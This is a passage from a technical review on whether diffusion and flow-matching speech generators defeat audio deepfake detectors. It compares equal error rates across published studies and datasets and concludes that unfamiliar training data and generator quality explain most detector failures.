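| Fricatives, such as "s" and "f" | 7.1% |
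| Pauses | 7.1% |
| Semivowels, such as "l" and "w" | 7.5% |
| Vowels | 8.2% |

The order fits their explanation, but the differences are small. The full detector had an EER of 7.5%, so almost any group alone seems to work nearly as well. One likely reason is that the components don't isolate the sounds very well. The component for "t", for example, can draw on features from the whole recording, not just the moments when the speaker says "t". XLS-R, which supplies the features, also mixes in information from neighboring sounds.

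The most useful sounds may also depend on the generator. In *Why Do You Say It Like That?*, Taylor, Panariello and colleagues (2026) trained a WavLM-based detector on ASVspoof 5 and estimated how much each speech sound contributed to a verdict of "fake". The generator accounted for 13.5% of the variation in this contribution for the vowel in "go" and 10.1% for "s". These figures measure how much the detector's use of a sound changes between generators, so they don't contradict the finding that vowels are less useful overall. Taylor and colleagues also found that two systems were much harder to detect than most, with EERs above 20%. One was YourTTS, which produces its waveform in one pass.

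The choice of features also affects which sounds differ most clearly from real speech. *PhonemeDF* (2026) compares 39 speech sounds from seven synthesis systems with real speech. Features from self-supervised encoders showed the clearest differences in stops, while hand-made spectral features showed them in fricatives and in vowels that change partway through, such as the one in "boy". VITS was closest to real speech, while MeloTTS was among the furthest from it. Both are one-pass systems, so the generation method alone doesn't determine how well a system pronounces individual sounds.

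Chhibber and colleagues cite a study of 23 modern speech generators that found accurate pitch but persistent errors in nasals and in consonants such as "t". The study traced the errors to the stage that turns text into a spectrogram, rather than to the vocoder. Most diffusion TTS systems do their denoising at that stage, so a vocoder with fewer artifacts won't correct a "t" or an "m" that the diffusion model gets wrong in the spectrogram.

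## Do detectors fail on diffusion speech?

Detectors trained on older fakes often fail on diffusion speech, sometimes with error rates close to guessing. Testing the claim that diffusion itself causes these failures requires a comparison with one-pass speech that is equally unfamiliar to the detector, and many studies don't make one.

### Three datasets from 2024

Bhagtani and colleagues trained five detectors on ASVspoof 2019 and tested them on DiffSSD. They then trained the same detectors on part of DiffSSD, using 9,690 real clips and 22,000 fakes, and tested them on the rest. These are the EERs:

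| Detector | ASVspoof 2019 | DiffSSD, before retraining | DiffSSD, after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LFCC with Gaussian mixtures | 3.67% | 36.73% | 22.04% |
| Mel-based coefficients with a ResNet | 11.58% | 55.06% | 6.69% |
| Spectrogram with a ResNet | 10.10% | 52.33% | 11.00% |
| PaSST (mel spectrogram with a transformer) | 5.26% | 32.25% | 3.53% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.30% | 48.53% | 3.00% |

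The wav2vec 2.0 detector fell from nearly perfect performance to chance, and retraining on new data brought its EER back down to 3%. Retraining also helped with generators that were not in the new data. Bhagtani and colleagues left out DiffGAN-TTS, UnitSpeech and the commercial service PlayHT, and the retrained PaSST still detected speech from most generators perfectly, including some of these three.

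The initial failure is hard to attribute to diffusion. Of the 42,500 fakes in the test portion, 17,500 come from diffusion systems and another 17,500 from the three systems that DiffSSD mislabels as diffusion. The EERs before retraining cover all the fakes together, so they don't show which ones the detectors missed. The real speech was also new to the detectors. It comes from LJ Speech and LibriSpeech, while the real speech in ASVspoof 2019 comes from VCTK.

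Du and colleagues avoided that second problem in DFADD by taking their real speech from VCTK. They generated 163,500 fakes, with each of five systems producing 300 sentences for each of 109 speakers. Detectors trained on ASVspoof data still had EERs above 30% on most of the five sets, so unfamiliar fakes can cause large errors even when the real speech is familiar. But the hardest set came from StyleTTS 2, which produces sound with a one-pass decoder and may not have used diffusion for its DFADD clips.

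Du and colleagues then trained AASIST-L on one set at a time and tested it on six other diffusion and flow-matching systems, with clips from those systems' demo pages. The columns give the training data:

| Test system | ASVspoof | Grad-TTS | NaturalSpeech 2 | StyleTTS 2 | Matcha-TTS | PFlow-TTS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VoiceBox | 47.62% | 53.77% | 64.70% | 50.13% | 36.69% | 60.80% |
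| VoiceFlow | 41.33% | 34.70% | 33.06% | 33.06% | 42.96% | 24.80% |
| NaturalSpeech 3 | 25.50% | 31.63% | 59.69% | 62.25% | 18.38% | 24.50% |
| CM-TTS | 43.46% | 20.26% | 10.13% | 10.13% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| DiffProsody | 35.94% | 62.50% | 28.13% | 25.00% | 25.00% | 25.00% |
| DiffAR | 69.42% | 74.73% | 50.53% | 27.39% | 25.27% | 4.26% |
| Average | 43.88% | 46.26% | 41.04% | 34.66% | 24.72% | 23.22% |

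Training on PFlow-TTS nearly halved the average EER, while training on Grad-TTS raised it slightly. Both sets use HiFi-GAN vocoders trained on VCTK, so the type of vocoder can't explain the difference. Du and colleagues conclude that flow-matching speech is better training material than diffusion speech.

In the individual results, though, training on one system didn't always help the detector with similar ones. After training on PFlow-TTS, the detector had an EER of 60.80% on VoiceBox, which also uses flow matching, but only 4.26% on DiffAR, which uses diffusion to generate the waveform. Training on NaturalSpeech 2 raised the EER on its successor, NaturalSpeech 3, from 25.50% to 59.69%. If all diffusion speech shared one set of artifacts, training on one version of a system should help with the next. The tests were probably small, however, because every EER for DiffProsody is a multiple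 of 1/64, which would fit a test with 32 real and 32 fake clips.

Firc and colleagues deliberately included one-pass systems for comparison. They had each system produce its own version of all 13,100 clips in LJ Speech, a collection of recordings by one woman, and tested three detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019. Overall, diffusion and other fakes were about equally detectable, but each detector had a different pattern:

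- A temporal convolutional network that classifies spectrograms had higher EERs on diffusion speech than on other fakes.
- An LFCC detector did best on DiffGAN-TTS and worse on Grad-TTS, ProDiff and DiffSpeech, although all four use diffusion with HiFi-GAN.
- A wav2vec 2.0 detector did particularly badly on VITS, a one-pass system, with an EER above 47%.

They also took spectrograms from one acoustic model, Tacotron 2, and changed only the vocoder, replacing its usual GAN vocoder with diffusion vocoders. This had no consistent effect on detection. The fakes became harder for the LFCC detector to catch, slightly harder for the spectrogram detector, and easier for the wav2vec 2.0 detector.

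Diffusion speech was noisier on average, which could help detectors. The noisiest clips came from systems that denoise a spectrogram and then use a GAN vocoder, so noise left over from denoising a waveform can't be the whole explanation. These results are preliminary, as Firc and colleagues acknowledge, because they cover only one speaker and three detectors.

### Nine vocoders and six TTS systems

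Mao and colleagues test each detector on each generator separately. They count 17 generators, but their results tables list only 15, made up of nine vocoders and six TTS systems. All eight detectors were trained on ASVspoof 2019, which doesn't include any of these generators.

For the vocoder tests, the researchers converted LibriSpeech recordings to mel spectrograms and back to audio. The table shows, for eight of the vocoders, the lowest EER that any detector achieved and the PESQ score. PESQ is an automatic measure of how close a copy sounds to the original, and higher is better.

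| Vocoder | Type | PESQ | Lowest EER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MelGAN | GAN | 3.00 | 0.57% |
| Parallel WaveGAN | GAN | 2.85 | 0.90% |
| DiffWave | Diffusion | 2.39 | 1.00% |
| FastDiff | Diffusion | 3.27 | 4.51% |
| SiFi-GAN | GAN | 3.17 | 14.37% |
| Vocos | GAN | 3.60 | 17.49% |
| RFWave | Diffusion | 3.82 | 23.58% |
| BigVGAN | GAN | 4.01 | 25.92% |

The easiest and hardest vocoders to detect are both GANs. Diffusion vocoders also range from very easy to very hard to detect, although one of these, RFWave, is more precisely a rectified-flow model, a form of flow matching. Mao and colleagues note that newer vocoders in both families are harder to detect than early ones.

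Ranking the vocoders by PESQ gives nearly the same order as ranking them by EER, with a rank correlation of 0.88. This makes sense, because a perfect copy of a recording would be impossible to detect. The exact figure means little with only eight vocoders, but sound quality clearly predicts detectability better here than whether the vocoder is a GAN or a diffusion model.

Three of the TTS systems use HiFi-GAN and differ in how they generate the spectrogram. FastSpeech 2 does it in one pass, Grad-TTS uses diffusion and Matcha-TTS uses flow matching.

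| Detector | FastSpeech 2 | Grad-TTS | Matcha-TTS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RawNet2 | 23.10% | 38.93% | 47.88% |
| RawPCDart | 33.08% | 49.97% | 48.36% |
| AASIST | 14.24% | 37.69% | 41.70% |
| RawBMamba | 49.16% | 23.07% | 24.29% |
| XLSR-AASIST | 41.22% | 3.42% | 35.85% |
| XLSR-Conformer | 26.72% | 2.31% | 49.85% |
| XLSR-SLS | 2.58% | 44.34% | 48.36% |
| XLSR-Conformer with TCM | 30.34% | 3.49% | 43.89% |

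Four detectors did better on FastSpeech 2 and four did better on Grad-TTS. XLSR-SLS and XLSR-Conformer use the same self-supervised encoder and training data, yet XLSR-SLS almost failed on Grad-TTS, while XLSR-Conformer detected it almost perfectly. Whether diffusion seems to defeat detectors therefore depends on which detector is tested.

Matcha-TTS was much harder to detect. The lowest EER any detector achieved on it was 24.29%. It is the only system the benchmark classes as flow-matching TTS, so Mao and colleagues' conclusion that flow matching evades detectors rests largely on it. Matcha-TTS also had the best automatic naturalness score of the six TTS systems, 3.31 out of 5. But naturalness doesn't fully explain its result, because YourTTS scored 3.29 and the lowest EER on it was only 5.46%.

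### Voices and recordings

FastSpeech 2, Grad-TTS and Matcha-TTS can't clone a voice from a short sample, so Mao and colleagues used each system's default voice, while the real speech came from 39 LibriSpeech speakers. A detector could therefore react to the voice or the system's training recordings rather than to how the system generates speech. The researchers also downloaded ready-made models, so two systems that "use HiFi-GAN" may not use the same trained network.

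Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AUDETER*, show that a detector's error rate can vary widely with the voice, even when the same system generates the speech. Their dataset contains about three million fakes from 11 TTS systems and 10 vocoders, made to match real recordings from four collections. For one system, OpenVoice 2, they used five voices. RawNet2's EER ranged from 21.1% to 63.2% across these voices, and XLSR-SLS's from 32.0% to 44.9%. For RawNet2, changing the voice made more difference than changing from FastSpeech 2 to Grad-TTS did in Mao and colleagues' benchmark.

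The choice of real speech can matter even more. Wang and colleagues trained an XLS-R detector on real clips from Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings, and on fakes from a single TTS system. They repeated this with five systems, including F5-TTS, which uses flow matching, and VITS, which works in one pass. The table shows the range of average EERs across these five detectors:

| Test fakes | Source of the real speech | Average EER |
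| --- | --- | --- |
| TTS | Common Voice | 9.7–17.8% |
| Re-vocoded speech | Common Voice | 44.2–49.6% |
| TTS | People's Speech | 45.5–66.9% |

Detectors trained on one TTS system detected many others fairly well, as long as the real speech came from the same collection. When the real speech came from another collection, they did only slightly better than guessing, or worse, even with the same TTS systems. They also did badly on re-vocoded real speech, probably because it keeps the timing and intonation of a human speaker. These differences are large enough to hide any moderate effect of diffusion.

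### The same recordings through 12 vocoders

*Less is More for Synthetic Speech Detection in the Wild* (Garg, Cai and colleagues, 2025) removes much of this variation by passing the same real recordings through 12 vocoders, all trained on the same collection of speech. Eleven are GANs, and the other, WaveGrad, uses diffusion. Each detector combines XLS-R with AASIST and was trained on re-vocoded speech from one vocoder that did not use diffusion.

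The table gives the average EER over six sources of speech, along with the results for Japanese speech and for YouTube recordings:

| Test vocoder | Average | Japanese speech | YouTube |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parallel WaveGAN | 7.05% | 0.02% | 18.85% |
| Multi-band MelGAN | 8.76% | 0.30% | 19.91% |
| StyleMelGAN | 11.47% | 1.02% | 21.38% |
| WaveGrad | 11.51% | 1.07% | 23.31% |
| UnivNet, version 1 | 14.18% | 3.88% | 23.93% |
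| UnivNet, version 2 | 18.44% | 7.09% | 26.50% |
| BigVSAN | 19.41% | 4.18% | 30.65% |
| HiFi-GAN | 20.50% | 10.20% | 26.68% |
| iSTFTNet | 21.09% | 10.11% | 29.79% |
| Vocos | 24.08% | 5.96% | 35.03% |
| APNet2 | 24.37% | 10.01% | 33.01% |
| BigVGAN | 34.64% | 26.33% | 39.94% |

WaveGrad was the fourth easiest to detect, although the detectors had never trained on diffusion speech. HiFi-GAN, released the same year, was much harder to detect, even though one of the detectors had trained on its speech. If diffusion itself defeated detectors, WaveGrad should have been among the hardest to detect.

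Of these studies, this one comes closest to changing only the generative method, though the vocoders also differ in size and structure. The only diffusion vocoder tested, WaveGrad, dates from 2020, so a modern one such as RFWave might still be as hard to detect as BigVGAN.

Garg and colleagues also tested whether newer vocoders are harder to detect. Using Japanese speech, they trained detectors on vocoders released up to a certain year and tested them on later ones. A detector trained on vocoders from 2018 to 2021 had an average EER of 8.41% on 2022 vocoders, but only 1.35% on 2023 vocoders and 1.08% on the one from 2024. The 2022 group includes BigVGAN, which is much of the reason that group was harder to detect. A later release date doesn't make a vocoder harder to detect.

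### Harder or only different

A detector can fail on new fakes because they contain little evidence, or because they contain evidence it hasn't learned to use. Müller, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Harder or Different?*, propose a way to separate these. Let E(A→B) be the EER of a detector trained on dataset A and tested on dataset B. The increase in errors when the detector moves from A to B can then be split into two parts:

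E(A→B) − E(A→A) = [E(B→B) − E(A→A)] + [E(A→B) − E(B→B)].

The first bracket is the hardness gap, which is large if B remains difficult even for a detector trained on B. The second is the difference gap, the part of the error that training on B would remove.

Müller and colleagues applied this to four detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019, after trimming silence from the start and end of every clip. These are the results for the wav2vec 2.0 detector, in percentage points of EER:

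| Test data | Total increase | Hardness | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASVspoof 2019, clips cut to 0.25 seconds | 23.1 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
| ASVspoof 2021 LA, sent through telephone systems | 11.8 | 0.6 | 11.2 |
| ASVspoof 2021 DF, with additional generators | 14.2 | 0.1 | 14.0 |
| In-the-Wild | 30.3 | 0.1 | 30.2 |

Very short clips were inherently harder because they contain less information. For the other datasets, nearly all the increase came from difference.

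The DiffSSD results allow a similar calculation for diffusion speech, which Müller and colleagues didn't study specifically. For the wav2vec 2.0 detector, hardness accounts for 2.7 points of the 48.2-point increase and difference accounts for 45.5. For the LFCC detector, hardness accounts for 18.4 points of the 33.1-point increase and difference accounts for 14.7. Hardness therefore depends on the detector as well as the speech. Hand-made features can miss evidence that a neural network learns to use.

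The method has limits. Müller and colleagues split each dataset at random, so a detector trained on B was tested on fakes from the same generators it was trained on. A small hardness gap therefore doesn't mean that the detector could detect fakes from a new generator. The detector may also have learned a shortcut, such as a difference in recording equipment between the real and fake clips. That would lower E(B→B) and make the fakes look easy to detect even if they contained few traces of synthesis. The difference gap also covers everything that changed between the datasets, including the real speech.

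Shin and colleagues' experiment with F5-TTS avoids some of these problems because only the acoustic model changed. On LibriSpeech, the EER of XLSR-SLS was four points higher for the fine-tuned F5-TTS than for the original, and about half of that gap came from a change in loudness. After XLSR-SLS was trained further on the new fakes, the gap fell to 0.3 points, less than the variation between training runs, so the modified speech had mainly been unfamiliar to the detector rather than inherently harder to detect.

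### Systems from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests include better generators, but their results don't divide neatly by generation method either. Mahapatra, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AffectDF*, tested detectors on 14 sets of emotional fake speech. For some of these sets they used F5-TTS and StyleTTS 2, which denoises only a style vector, with two collections of real speech, one acted and one from podcasts. The table shows some of the EERs:

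| Detector | Training data | StyleTTS 2, acted | F5-TTS, acted | StyleTTS 2, podcasts | F5-TTS, podcasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AASIST | ASVspoof 2019 | 49.48% | 60.33% | 62.31% | 48.23% |
| AASIST | ASVspoof 5 | 14.67% | 38.56% | 22.04% | 39.81% |
| XLSR-Mamba | ASVspoof 2019 | 27.42% | 53.70% | 27.05% | 25.57% |
| XLSR-Mamba | ASVspoof 5 | 41.30% | 35.04% | 35.41% | 37.03% |
| RawNet2 | AffectDF | 1.58% | 1.35% | 2.63% | 2.69% |

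On the podcast speech, F5-TTS was easier to detect than StyleTTS 2 for all six detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019, but harder for all five trained on ASVspoof 5. The test clips were the same, so the order depends on the training data as well as the generators. RawNet2, an old and simple detector, detected both almost equally well after training on AffectDF, whose training portion contains neither system. But each collection supplied only four test speakers, so individual voices could have affected the results.

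Even standard tests can give very different results for nominally the same detector. Mahapatra and colleagues report an EER of 25.43% on ASVspoof 5 for XLSR-SLS trained on ASVspoof 2019, whereas Mao and colleagues report 1.73%. Different test clips or different trained versions of the detector may explain the gap. Either way, comparing a diffusion system in one study with a GAN in another is risky.

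The company UncovAI, which has its own commercial detector, tested three recent TTS systems in *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models*. It generated 4,000 clips with each system, using lines from everyday dialogues. Dia2 and Maya1 generate codec tokens. These are the EERs of three published detector designs:

| Detector | Dia2 | Maya1 | MeloTTS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
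| Whisper with MesoNet | 27.20% | 35.95% | 17.05% |
| XLSR-SLS | 7.07% | 17.60% | 27.10% |
| XLSR-AASIST | 9.18% | 19.57% | 23.25% |

The paper classes MeloTTS as a flow-matching system and therefore concludes that detectors like XLSR-SLS struggle with flow matching. But it also describes MeloTTS as built on VITS, which generates speech in one pass. The confusion may come from the normalizing flow inside VITS, which is unrelated to step-by-step generation. The result is therefore another detector failure on one-pass speech. None of the three systems, as the paper describes them, generates speech by diffusion or flow matching.

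Wang and colleagues also found that existing detectors generally had more trouble with newer TTS systems. The systems they tested include CosyVoice and F5-TTS, which use flow matching, but also language models that generate codec tokens. They suggest that the large-scale pretraining many recent systems share has changed the acoustic character of synthetic speech.

### When retraining works

If unfamiliarity is the main problem, suitable new training data should solve much of it. Wang and colleagues trained detectors on two of AUDETER's four collections of real speech and the matching fakes, then tested them on audiobook recordings from another. In a second experiment, they trained on only five TTS systems and five vocoders and tested on the remaining generators. These are the average EERs:

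| Detector | All generators, before | All generators, after | Unseen generators, before | Unseen generators, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XLSR-SLS | 22.4% | 1.4% | 22.0% | 1.8% |
| XLSR-AASIST | 27.9% | 2.6% | 29.2% | 2.1% |
| RawNet2 | 34.6% | 15.9% | 33.2% | 28.4% |

XLSR-SLS did almost as well on unseen generators as on familiar ones, while RawNet2, a much smaller network, gained little on the unseen ones. These results suggest that a large pretrained network helps with unfamiliar fakes if its training data is varied enough, although Müller and colleagues doubted that larger networks would help much.

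Variety in the real speech seems especially important. When Wang and colleagues trained XLSR-SLS on fakes from all 21 generators but took real speech only from Common Voice, its EER on In-the-Wild was 12.13%. Adding People's Speech and its matching fakes lowered the EER to 4.17%. This also gave the detector more training data, which may explain part of the improvement.

Garg and colleagues, by contrast, got better results with less varied training data. Across six sources of speech, a detector trained only on HiFi-GAN copies of one woman's recordings had an average EER of 9.14%. Detectors trained on six of the study's seven training vocoders had EERs between 13.6% and 14.8%, even when HiFi-GAN was among the six. Combining five detectors, each trained on HiFi-GAN copies of four speakers' recordings, gave an EER of 5.70% on In-the-Wild. Wang and colleagues got a similar result using about 3,400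 hours of fake speech.

Garg and colleagues suspect that detectors trained on older vocoders learn shortcuts because those vocoders have obvious flaws. Ricker and colleagues explained their results on images in a similar way. Training on more generators may therefore help only if their fakes are good enough that the detector has to learn subtle evidence.

Diffusion could supply difficult fakes for training detectors. *Diffusion Reconstruction towards Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of reconstructing audio to make such examples, and diffusion worked best. The paper's best detector had a significantly lower average equal error rate (EER) than the baseline. That detector also combined its encoder's layers differently and used a new training objective, so the diffusion examples weren't responsible for the whole gain.

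Retraining can also fail. Mahapatra and colleagues trained detectors on AffectDF alone, whose training portion has nearly 81,000 fakes but only four speakers. XLSR-Mamba's EER on new generators in AffectDF was 41.60%, worse than the 29.78% it had after training on ASVspoof 2019. Its EER on ASVspoof 2019 rose from 0.20% to 46.47%. A large number of new fakes is not enough if the voices are too similar, and training only on new fakes can make a detector lose its ability to catch old ones.

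### What best explains the failures

The best explanation for the sharp rise in error rates is that the detectors' training data did not include speech from the synthesis systems they were tested on. Retraining on sufficiently varied new data removed most of the errors for both diffusion and one-pass systems.

Quality explains better than absence from the training data why some unfamiliar generators are so much harder to detect than others. None of the vocoders in Mao and colleagues' benchmark was in the detectors' training data, yet the lowest EERs ranged from 0.57% to 25.92%. A vocoder that copies speech closely probably leaves weaker versions of the traces that detectors have learned to recognize, whatever its training method. Age matters mainly because newer generators tend to be better, though Garg and colleagues' results for 2022 and 2023 show that this isn't always so.

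Diffusion may still have a small effect of its own. Firc and colleagues' spectrogram detector did worse on diffusion speech, and Cheng and colleagues found diffusion reconstructions the most useful as difficult examples. But none of these studies tested whether detectability changes when only the number of sampling steps changes, or when the same network is trained for one-pass synthesis instead of diffusion.

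Both experiments look feasible. A single trained WaveGrad network can run with six steps or 1,000, so researchers could generate the same clips both ways and test the same detectors on them. To compare training methods, they could build on the work of Mehta and colleagues, who have already trained the Grad-TTS network with both diffusion and flow matching. They could train a similar network to produce spectrograms in one pass, then use the same vocoder for all three models. This would show whether the way a spectrogram is generated affects detection when nearly everything else stays the same.
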